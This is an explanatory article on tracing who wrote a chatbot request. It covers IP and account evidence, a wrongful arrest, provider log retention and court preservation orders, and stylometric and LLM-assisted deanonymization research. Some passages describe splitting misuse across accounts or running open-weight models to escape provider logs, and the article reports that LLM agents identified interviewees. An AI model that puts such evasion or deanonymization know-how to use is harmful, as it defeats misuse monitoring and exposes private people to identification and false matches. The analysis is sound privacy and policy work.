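Investigators can look for several signs that someone relayed traffic through a household's connection. An account may be set to a language that nobody in the household speaks, or move between distant cities faster than a person could travel. Dozens of unrelated accounts may use the same home IP address in one week. None of these signs is conclusive, since a family on holiday or a student house could explain some of them. Searching the home's router and computers can provide better evidence. If the log lists a device that nobody in the home has ever owned,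 and one of their computers contains relay malware, the household is probably a victim. If police can get the relay's own records, they may be able to trace the traffic one step further back.

An IP address may not identify a person even when no one is being deceptive. Mobile phone companies often put many customers behind one public IP address at the same time. To tell them apart, the company usually needs the exact second and the port number, which distinguishes connections that share the address. If the AI provider did not keep the port number, the phone company may only be able to offer a list of customers. An investigator could compare that list with people who had a reason to target the hospital, but the address alone would not identify any of them.

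### Customers the provider cannot see

When a request comes through an intermediary, the account in the provider's log belongs to a business that may have nothing to do with the request. Suppose the payroll email came through the small company's app for drafting office emails. One of the app's customers would be the first suspect, but the email could also have come from the company's staff or from an outsider with a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program use an account. Okta's batch included such keys, and a thief's prompts would appear in the log under the victim's name.

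The company's server logs can help distinguish these possibilities. If its server sent OpenAI a matching request at 9.40, the request probably came through the app, and the company can look up the customer. If the server sent nothing, somebody used the key from elsewhere, and OpenAI's log should contain an IP address other than the server's. A missing safety identifier would also suggest this, if the company normally sends one.

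Investigators who already suspect Dana can also start from her email address. They can ask the company to hash it with its usual method and compare the result with the identifier in OpenAI's log. A match would show that the request came from the customer account registered to that address. But Dana's brother could have opened the app on her laptop as easily as ChatGPT, so investigators still wouldn't know which of the three people with access to the laptop sent the request.

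### When weak identifiers add up

Investigators have a good answer to most of these objections because they seldom rely on one identifier. Any one record may mislead because of a wrong address, a stolen password or a false name, but several independent records are unlikely to point to the same innocent person by chance. A phone number, a payment card and a reference to a recent operation could together make a strong case, even if a defence lawyer can explain away each one.

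The reply holds only if the clues are independent. Police in Avondale, Arizona, had several clues that agreed, and they arrested the wrong man.

Just after midnight on 14 March 2018, somebody in a white Honda shot Joseph Knight nine times outside his apartment. Police had video of the car but could not read the number plate. They sent Google a geofence warrant, a warrant for data on devices that were in a given area at a given time. Google returned four accounts, one of which belonged to Jorge Molina, who owned a white Honda. According to Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*, whoever was using the account that night had also searched for "shooting in Avondale".

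Police arrested him at work in December 2018 and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. A police spokesman later defended the arrest by citing the Google data. "That information together combined gave us probable cause," he said, according to FOX 10's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*.

Molina had an old phone that was still signed in to his accounts, and his stepfather was using it. The stepfather also drove Molina's car, often without permission. One person using both could account for the location data, the search and the Honda. Each clue may have been accurate, but police treated evidence about the household's phone and car as evidence about Molina.

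Some invented numbers make the error easier to see. Suppose that each of the three clues is 20 times as likely if Molina was the gunman as if a random resident of Avondale was. Multiplied together, they favour Molina by

20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 to 1.

Now compare Molina with his stepfather. If either could have had the phone and the car that night, each clue is about as likely for one man as for the other, and the result is

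1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The clues were strong evidence against a random stranger, but they did not help distinguish Molina from the person most likely to be confused with him. The 8,000 is also too high, because the search and the location came from the same account and so were not separate clues. Dana's account name, device name and home IP address likewise make an outsider unlikely but do not help distinguish her from Marco.

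Records from companies unconnected to Molina's Google account cleared him. Uber receipts and text messages showed that he was at home, two miles away, at about 12.11 a.m., a minute before the shooting. His lawsuit claims that police had warning signs before the arrest. On another date, Google's data had placed him at a retirement community in Scottsdale while his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town. Seven weeks before the arrest, police had also obtained records showing that his stepfather was driving the car when it was once impounded. A detective recommended Molina's release the day after the arrest, but Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job. Prosecutors never charged him. In March 2019, police in California arrested the stepfather in connection with Knight's murder and another killing.

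Having a name can also influence the evidence police gather afterward. In its brief, the Innocence Project cites a study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had once declared a match. The researchers told them that the prints came from a famous mistaken identification, and four out of five changed their minds. From this and similar research, the Innocence Project argues that detectives who trust a computer-generated lead may read later evidence as confirming it. The Innocence Project was arguing for one side of a case, and the study did not involve chat logs. But the concern applies to a detective who learns from an AI provider that the account is Dana's and then asks the lodger whether Dana has been behaving oddly.

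Evidence that predates the log or comes from another source is therefore valuable even when there is little of it. In the Missouri car park case, the chat and the location data both came from the student's phone. A borrowed phone could have explained both, but not the shoe prints or the witness who recognised him in the photos.

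## The case for keeping fewer identifying records

Privacy advocates think that AI companies should keep much less log data, whether a log identifies Dana or only Dana's account. Reliable logs expose the private lives of hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. When the logs are unreliable, they can also lead to the jailing of an innocent person like Jorge Molina, who was held for six days.

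### Why stored records attract demands

After the Maine warrant, Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, summarized the argument as "if you keep it, they will come". A company that stores data in a form it can read will eventually get a government request for somebody's records. Once other agencies learn that the company can answer, they send requests too, and each request yields more data when the company stores more.

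OpenAI's numbers fit this prediction so far. It received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the previous six months, and more than 760 in the first half of 2026. But more than a billion people use its models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, so even if each request covered several accounts, governments asked about only a few users in every million. Advocates conclude that nearly everything in the logs concerns people whom no investigator will ever need to identify. Safety teams could reply that government requests understate misuse, since OpenAI sent NCMEC about one child-safety report for every 8,000 weekly users in the first half of 2026.

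Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights non-profit, told Forbes that AI companies should think about "how to limit the amount of data they collect on their users". Lynch and Pfefferkorn both accept that the Maine warrant was narrow enough, but they worry about future warrants. Pfefferkorn argues that if OpenAI could find the one account that sent a particular prompt, it could presumably also list every account that sent a more common one.

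EFF gives examples of prompts that nobody would want on such a list, such as how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest, or escape an abusive relationship. It argues that people will hold back from using chatbots if they lack privacy protections. That is plausible but hard to measure. ChatGPT kept growing through eighteen months of headlines about warrants and court orders, but that growth doesn't show whether people avoided typing certain prompts.

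### How Google put location history out of reach

Advocates want AI companies to follow Google, which stopped storing the movements of everyone who had switched on Location History in one database, Sensorvault. To answer a geofence warrant, Google had to search the data of about 592 million people, according to the Sun Journal. Lynch, writing for EFF in December 2023, objected that the only evidence behind such a warrant was that a crime had happened somewhere and that the criminal probably carried a phone. After Google started complying, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

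That month Google announced that it would store Location History on the user's own device by default, delete the data after three months by default instead of keeping it for at least 18, and encrypt any backup so that Google itself could not read it. A Google employee said the company did this explicitly to end geofence warrants, according to Police Magazine's *Google to No Longer Respond to Geofence Warrants* (2023). EFF also cites Apple as an example of a company that resisted these warrants by collecting less data.

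The change had a drawback, because geofence warrants also led police to people who had committed crimes. Investigators used them to find phones at the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. Lynch called that example "a really tough one" but still objected, saying that mass warrants mean "we have to trust the government to make the right decisions". Police with probable cause can still ask Google for a particular user's other location records.

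Chatbots are harder to redesign than location history. A phone can store its own location history because Google doesn't need that data to run the phone, but a chatbot company's servers have to read a prompt to answer it. The company has no technical need to keep the conversation afterwards, though. It could store the history on the user's device or encrypt it under a key that only the user holds, but it could then no longer review the conversation if something went wrong. In the United States, this choice is largely up to the company. Pfefferkorn quotes the law student Jackie O'Neil, who wrote that without a way to make companies retain data, police are "at the mercy of large private companies".

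### What shorter records would cost

Investigations are slow. The agents in Maine asked for chats that were about five months old, and eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the shooting. If OpenAI had erased every chat after 30 days, it would have had none left from the banned account by the time of the shooting. The Tumbler Ridge case is the better argument for long retention, because the Maine agents identified their suspect without OpenAI's spreadsheet.

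Old records can also clear people, as Uber receipts and text messages cleared Molina. If a thief had used Dana's account to write the payroll email, the login records from that week could help clear her, but only if OpenAI had kept them. Even defence lawyers who distrust logs therefore have a reason to want them kept.

Safety teams make a different argument, about detection. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so software cannot catch it by checking each exchange and then deleting the record. One account might ask for a hospital's staff structure, another for a polite payroll email and a third for a sign-in page, and none of these requests would look alarming alone. Anthropic adds that some misuse involves business customers' stolen logins,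 which are hard to spot without watching for unusual traffic. OpenAI accepts that some risks become visible only across several interactions, but it disagrees about who needs to hold the data. Neither company has said how many cases it caught only because it had kept the logs.

The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims complain that the attacker was able to register again after the ban, which proof of identity at sign-up might have prevented. Their main complaint, however, is that OpenAI did not tell the police about the first account, and more records would not have changed that decision.

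### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The retention periods below for consumer chats come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Those for business access come from OpenAI's developer guide and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini app) |
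|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years, de-identified, for training if the user allows it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted or temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after deletion | 72 hours for temporary chats; deletion does not remove chats that staff have reviewed |
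| Flagged chats | No fixed period; longer than 30 days if security or the law requires | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat; no fixed period for fraud and abuse prevention |
| Business access by default | API safety logs up to 30 days; some stored features until the customer deletes them | API prompts and responses up to 30 days; at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
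| Business access with no stored content | By approval; OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse | By approval; Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks | Separate terms for work and school accounts |

These periods mostly apply to what people typed. Account details can last longer, and Google keeps some data, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google account. An investigator also depends on other companies' records. If Dana's internet company has already erased its record of which subscriber had which IP address, an address in an old chat log may not identify anyone.

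Anthropic can delete a flagged chat after two years but keep its safety score for another five. During those five years, the company might have a record that software judged Dana's chat fraudulent, but nobody could read the chat to check. The score would be poor evidence against her, because she could not show that the software had misread a security training exercise.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days from its most capable models, even for business customers whose earlier agreements provided for no storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic had announced an alternative by early September, but "Drops" in the title is too strong. In November the 30-day minimum was still the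 default, and Anthropic was offering eligible customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models while it built the alternative.

Some business records last much longer than 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when the company captures transcripts for business customers of sessions on employees' own computers, in tools such as Claude Code, it stores them for six years by default, though an employer can set a different period. A work account may therefore be less private than a personal one.

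### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

For several months in 2025, OpenAI could not keep its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days because of a lawsuit unrelated to its users. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work, and they wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

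OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also didn't affect API customers whose agreements stopped OpenAI from storing anything, because there was nothing to preserve. These customers' case is the clearest evidence for the advocates' view that a court or a police force can't obtain a record that a company never made.

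District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. EFF called the idea that people who delete chats are probably infringers "simply false". People have many other reasons to delete a conversation, especially one about their health or marriage, and the order required OpenAI to keep those conversations too.

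OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that a follow-up order in October let the publishers keep access to what OpenAI had already saved and required it to hold data on accounts that the Times had flagged. The Maine agents applied for their warrant while the first order was in force. There is no sign that their suspect deleted anything, but if he had deleted chats in late April, OpenAI might still have had them in September. OpenAI had said it would use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations, which include complying with a search warrant.

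The second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million with the identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says it has complied.

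Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample of 20 million conversations was drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). If that is right, about 2,000 conversations mattered to the case. The judges disagreed. OpenAI's defence is that training on the articles was fair use, and conversations that contain no articles can help a court decide whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers.

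Both judges relied on three safeguards: the small sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the sample. Stein added that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones had been tapped, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Removing names is the weakest safeguard, because other personal details in the text could still lead a determined reader to the person who wrote it. The court order matters more because it forbids lawyers from trying to identify the writers.

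In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described them as anonymous and "recently discovered". The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company that wants to keep fewer records therefore has to start early, because deleting them after someone has sued can look like misconduct. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question in November 2026.

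OpenAI presented itself in this dispute as the defender of its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". That is a little unfair, since many users want to reread their old chats. But most of the 20 million were presumably chats that users simply had not deleted, and a default limit like Google's 18 months would have removed many of them before the publishers asked for them.

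### What identity checks would and would not fix

OpenAI and Anthropic still ask only some of their users for proof of identity. Under the strictest control, Anthropic gives only approved partner organisations access to its Mythos models. Anthropic then knows which bank or laboratory is using the model, but the partner has to identify the employee.

Universal identity checks would make false names much harder to use and would help keep out banned users who return. If OpenAI had checked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's identity document for both accounts, it could have compared the records and refused the second account. It would have needed to check the first account before the ban, when there was no reason to single it out, so checking only suspicious users would probably have come too late.

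Identity checks would do little to show who was using an account, since a verified account can still be lent or stolen. They might even make wrong identifications more likely, if detectives assumed the verified person was the one typing, and they would make stolen accounts more valuable to criminals.

Persona, the outside firm that holds the images, would also have to protect many more images of passports and faces, which police could request and thieves could try to steal. Someone seeking advice about an abusive partner might leave the site rather than show a passport first.

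A person can avoid both the checks and the logs by running an open-weight model on their own computer. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The conversation never reaches a provider, so no provider log exists. If Marco had written the payroll email this way, police would have had to find traces of it on the laptop or in the hospital's inboxes. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may keep logs like any other provider.

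Advocates of keeping fewer records can fairly argue that strict identity checks would burden ordinary users while careful criminals switched to running models on their own machines. Not every criminal could do this, because running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill. Most offenders in the published cases took no precautions, and checks and logs would still catch people like them. They would catch fewer of the careful criminals, who are the most important to catch.

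### Designs that keep the person and the text apart

Companies have options between keeping everything and keeping nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are building systems that leave business customers in control of the text while automated software looks for patterns across related conversations. When OpenAI's software finds such a pattern, the company learns the type and severity of the alert, and the customer gets the full details, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose staff can review them.

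This works well when the culprit is an outsider with a stolen key or one employee among thousands, because the customer wants to find them and has the records to do it. It works badly when the customer is the culprit, because a fraudster who runs a small company could receive the alert about the fraud and control the only copy of the evidence. OpenAI can withdraw the no-storage arrangement from a particular customer for a given model if it needs to investigate severe risks, but it has to notify the customer in writing first.

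A provider could also store conversations under random numbers and keep the list linking those numbers to names elsewhere, under different staff. Google does something similar with the chats it sends to outside reviewers, which it disconnects from users' accounts. Separation protects people from curious employees and from a thief who steals only one of the two sets. It doesn't protect them from a warrant, because the provider can recombine the sets. Destroying the list after a fixed time would prevent that, though the writer may still be identifiable from the text.

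Aggregate analysis goes further. Software counts what users are doing and reports only groups above a certain size, so staff might learn that 300 accounts asked for hospital payroll emails this week without seeing any individual account. That could be enough for a provider to warn hospitals or retrain its filters. Police could not use it to find out who wrote to Dana's hospital, and advocates would say that is the purpose of the design.

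Keeping only flagged chats for long periods, as Anthropic does, is probably the easiest compromise to defend. It spares most users from long retention and would have covered the eight months before Tumbler Ridge. But a false flag leaves an innocent person's conversation on file for two years, and some useful evidence would never raise a flag. The Maine agents searched for a chat about Sherlock Holmes and Star Trek, which no safety filter would have flagged.

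### Questions that divide the three views

Some of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could, in principle, measure:

- How often does a provider log lead police to the right person?
- When an account produces a criminal request, how often was someone other than its owner using it?
- Can writing style tell apart two people who use one account, and how often would it pick the wrong one?
- Did the account's user write the logged text at all? People paste in other people's words, and software can send prompts while its owner is asleep.
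- How much misuse would a provider miss if it erased chats after 72 hours instead of 30 days, or 30 days instead of two years? Only the providers have the data to find out.
- Would identity checks stop determined offenders, or send them to stolen accounts and open-weight models?

Other questions are for courts and legislators:

- May a court order a provider to search everybody's chats for a prompt? *Chatrie* concerned location data, and Pfefferkorn doubted before the ruling that it would settle the matter for AI.
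- How much privacy do people give up by typing into a company's chatbot? EFF compares chats to letters, while Stein stressed that users had handed them over voluntarily. Panellists whose discussion the law firm Perkins Coie summarised thought that the answer could depend on how a service collects, stores and shares its users' messages.
- How much evidence from outside the log does a prosecutor need before a jury may treat the messages as the defendant's?
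- Should the law set a minimum period for keeping chat logs, a maximum, or neither?

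## Whether writing style can identify the author of a chat

If Marco typed the payroll request on Dana's laptop, the connection and account records would point to Dana, but the words would be Marco's. Stylometry, which measures features of writing to judge who wrote a text, could therefore help identify the person typing, which is what the rest of the log does worst. In published tests it works quite well when there are only a few candidates and plenty of their writing to compare. It does much worse when the text is a short prompt and the author could be anybody.

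### How software compares two texts

Stylometry assumes that everyone has an idiolect, a set of language habits that is fairly stable and, taken as a whole, unusual. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the bomber Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected an anonymous manifesto to his other writings because very few people use all twelve, though millions use each one.

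Software mostly measures subtle features of writing, such as how long the words and sentences are, how varied the vocabulary is and how often each punctuation mark appears. It also counts function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", because people choose them without much thought and find them hard to disguise. Many methods add character n-grams, which are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation. These pick up habits such as leaving the apostrophe out of "don't".

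Burrows' Delta is a common way to compare two texts. For each frequent word, the software measures how far each text's rate of use is from the average writer's, in standard deviations (the typical spread between writers). It then averages the gaps between the two texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use "but" 5 times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The disputed text uses it 9 times per 1,000 words, Dana's messages 8 times and Marco's 4 times. The disputed text is then 2 standard deviations above average, Dana is 1.5 above and Marco is 0.5 below. The gap is 0.5 for Dana and 2.5 for Marco, so Dana is the closer match on this word. The software repeats the calculation for many other frequent words, and the writer with the smallest average gap is the closest match overall.

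Newer methods use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. What counts as similar depends on how developers trained the network. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested this by shuffling the words in test messages. The accuracy of a network trained to recognise authors fell from 71% to about 21%, because shuffling destroys most of a person's style. A general-purpose network's accuracy fell only from 39% to 36%, which suggests that it had been matching subjects rather than styles. The difference matters in Dana's case because Marco works at the hospital and Dana works for one of its suppliers, so both might write about its staff and invoices.

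### Checking one author, choosing among several and searching everybody

An examiner can ask whether Dana wrote the request, which of the three residents wrote it, or which of all the account holders wrote it. The examiner takes the same measurements for each question, but the chance of a mistake differs.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested all three tasks on news articles. They gave a language model the measured features of an article and of a journalist's earlier work, and asked how likely it was that the same person wrote both. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches that the method finds). When they checked a single named journalist, F1 was 0.83 with up to 500 earlier articles and 0.67 with only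 10. With ten possible journalists, it was 0.36 even with 500 articles each. When the software searched a large database of journalists for the author, its first guess was right for about 8% of articles.

When three people share a flat, software that must attribute a request to one of them will do so even if a thief with a stolen password typed it. An examiner needs a method that can also return "none of them".

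### Why prompts are hard material

Journalists write hundreds of long articles, but prompts are short. In *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), half of the prompts were no longer than 98 characters, or roughly 20 words. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the user typed in a conversation and still reports a median of 45 words in one large collection. The equivalent figures for standard stylometry collections are 335 words for blog posts and 510 for news stories. The payroll conversation has two prompts, perhaps 40 words in all.

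Many of the words in a prompt may belong to somebody else. People paste in emails, contracts and error messages, so an examiner may end up analyzing the style of the lawyer who drafted a contract. Translation software replaces the writer's vocabulary and sentence structure with its own. Even without translation, the language used can affect how easy a writer is to identify. Mikros reports that the same authors, writing on the same topics, were easier to identify in English than in Greek. The choice of language can also be a strong clue, such as when a prompt is in Portuguese and only one of the possible users speaks it.

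Writing with AI help may be the biggest obstacle to identifying authors by style. Malik and Awan had a small language model rewrite 200 blog posts by 50 authors to make them clearer and more professional. Their author-recognition network correctly attributed 81.5% of the originals but only 15% of the rewritten versions. For workplace emails, accuracy dropped from 71% to 19%. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss, but having it correct only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy much less. More text didn't solve the problem. Among 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify the author every time, but with rewritten posts accuracy levelled off at about 50%.

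An examiner would want to identify and exclude prompts that an AI has polished. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that this will be difficult. It compared 45,000 texts by people and by AI with 273,420 AI-edited texts, and found that editing does not simply produce a weaker version of the pattern in fully AI-written text.

The payroll email itself is no use for stylometry, since ChatGPT wrote it. Only the request that produced it could show Marco's habits.

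### Tests on real prompts

Patel and colleagues took the opening prompts of 20 conversations from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that people had through an intermediary. They trained software on most of these prompts and tested it on the rest. When the author was certain to be among the roughly 830 candidates, the software's first guess was right for 64% of prompts, compared with about one in a thousand for random guessing.

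The software did much worse when it also had to reject strangers. When Patel and colleagues set it so that only 1% of strangers' prompts would match someone in the group, it accepted about 17% of the prompts that people in the group had written.

The 64% probably overstates how well style alone identifies people. The best versions of the software compared the words themselves, so they could recognise someone who kept asking about the same subject. Ten traditional style features, such as word length and punctuation, identified only 25% on their own. Patel and colleagues explain that people's style changes with the task, so one person's request for code looks different from their factual question. They also list no filter for repeated prompts, and Pham and colleagues found many near-identical conversations in WildChat, most of which appeared to come from automated programs.

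Pham and colleagues removed such duplicates and set a more realistic task. They treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous and tried to match them to users from earlier periods. Some of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations, so they should not have been matched to anyone. When the software was set to allow wrong matches for 10% of these newcomers, it re-identified about 10% of the known WildChat users from at least one conversation. If half of the anonymous users were newcomers, at least as many matches would be wrong as right.

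The same method re-identified 50–75% of the users of SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding assistants. This group was much smaller, with about 30 known users to find, and programmers often return to the same project for weeks. Rewriting the prompts to disguise the author's style made little difference in either collection. This doesn't necessarily contradict Malik and Awan, because Pham and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding, which can still match the topic when the style has been disguised. They also counted a user as re-identified if just one conversation identified them.

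Neither team had verified author labels for WildChat. Patel and colleagues treated each IP address as one person, and Pham and colleagues treated each combination of IP address, browser and language setting as one person. Both argue that these rough labels make their results too low, which is right when one person appears under several addresses. But both rules would count Dana, Marco and the lodger as one author whenever they used the same laptop. The software would then be scored as correct for linking a chat to their flat, even if it couldn't tell which of them wrote it, which is the harder task.

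No published study measures how often stylometry errs on a provider's own logs with authors whose identity somebody has verified.

### Matching by what people disclose

The agents in the Maine case identified the forum administrator from personal details he had disclosed, not from his writing style. Language models can now do this kind of work in minutes. Linking disclosed facts to a person relies on what a text is about, which stylometry tries to ignore.

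*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage system for identifying people from their posts. A language model first extracts facts such as jobs, cities and hobbies from a person's posts. An embedding search then finds the most similar candidate profiles, and a stronger model compares these in detail and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives a name only if its confidence score is high enough.

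In one test of an automated identification system, researchers took 987 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and names. The system then searched for each person's account among about 89,000 forum users. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of them, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. People who disclosed more were much easier to find. A separate test compared two sets of posts from Reddit users who discussed films. At a setting where 90% of answers were right, it identified 3% of users with one film in common between the sets and 48% of those with ten or more. Someone who has told a chatbot about their life for two years is probably closer to the second group.

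Researchers have already tried to identify people from real chatbot conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 interviewees and named 11, and they judged 9 of those names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key, so "correct" means a human checker found the match convincing.

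*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from 822 artificial interviews, which were based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best models each identified 47–48% of them. For the six strongest set-ups, 89–97% of the answers that the model marked as high confidence were right. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without searching the web, using what they had learned about these people in training. Removing names and places with standard software changed little. In a sample of 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of cases.

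These people had public careers and had chosen to discuss them online, so they were easier to find than most chatbot users. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people interviewed in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found convincing matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Wrong matches can also harm the people named. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave a different answer, 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person.

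It is not always clear whether a model identifies an author by style or by facts in the text. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes giving 125 words of unpublished writing about a television programme to Claude Opus 4.7. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model named the author, the journalist Kelsey Piper, every time she tried it with short unpublished passages. The model could have recognised her style, her interests or both. Semafor's writer repeated the experiment with part of his 2019 book, which is a weaker test because the model may have been trained on the book. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

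In the post *claude knows who you are*, a little-known blogger describes the informal test closest to a provider log. Claude identified the blogger from the standing instructions they had written for it, even after they had removed their location and some of their most recognisable preferences. A provider would normally have such instructions, but the blogger, too, had public writing that the model could compare with the instructions. If Dana has never published anything, a model can't recognise her from her style unless investigators supply samples of her writing.

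| Test | Text | Candidates | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | One prompt by a known user | About 830 users | 64% | 36% |
| Pham and colleagues, WildChat | Recent conversations, matched to older ones | Earlier users, from a pool of 25,357 | About 10% of known users | 10% of newcomers matched to somebody |
| Pham and colleagues, SWE-Chat | Recent coding sessions, matched to older ones | Earlier users, from a pool of 146 | 50–75% of known users | 10% of newcomers matched to somebody |
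| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn | Profiles, matched to forum accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 1% of matches |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit | One person's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 profiles | About a third | 1% of matches |
| Wen and Li | Artificial interviews | Anyone on the web | 47–48% for the best models | 3–11% of confident answers from the six strongest set-ups |

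### What a 1% false match rate means

The false match rate is the share of non-authors whom a method would report as a match. Suppose a method has a false match rate of 1% and always matches the true author, which is far better than any result in the tests on real prompts.

If the request came from an office account that 50 people could use, and each is equally likely to have written it, the method will match the author and, on average, 49 × 0.01 = 0.49 of the others. The chance that a matched person is the author is

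1 ÷ (1 + 0.49) ≈ 0.67.

A provider with 1.2 billion users could run the same method on everybody. It would match the author and about

1,200,000,000 × 0.01 = 12 million

innocent people. The method is no worse than it was in the office, but there are far more people for it to be wrong about.

With only three residents, the chance that a match is right is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02), or about 98%, if the 1% false-match rate holds for the people in the flat. Researchers usually measure that rate between strangers, and a brother and sister who went to the same school may write alike. If the method would wrongly match Marco 30% of the time and the lodger 1%, the chance that a match with Dana is right falls to 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%.

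Real methods also sometimes fail to identify the author. If the method identified the author only one time in five, a match in the 50-person office would be right about 29% of the time.

A search may also fail because the author isn't among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues allow for this with the formula

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of people who have a true match among the candidates. Of those people, the method matches a share T correctly and a share W to someone else. It also matches a share F of the people who have no true match. When π is tiny, the reliability of a match depends mainly on F.

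The researchers estimate that, even if only one person in 10,000 has a true match, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of those people with 90% precision. That would be remarkable, but the evidence is weak. Out of a million people, 100 would have a true match and the system would find 9, so it could make only one wrong match to reach 90% precision. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 people without a match. Even if it made no wrong matches in that test, its true error rate could still be several hundred per million.

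### How forensic linguists report a match

A bare verdict that Dana wrote the prompt would hide all these assumptions. Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if Dana wrote it) ÷ P(evidence, if someone else wrote it).

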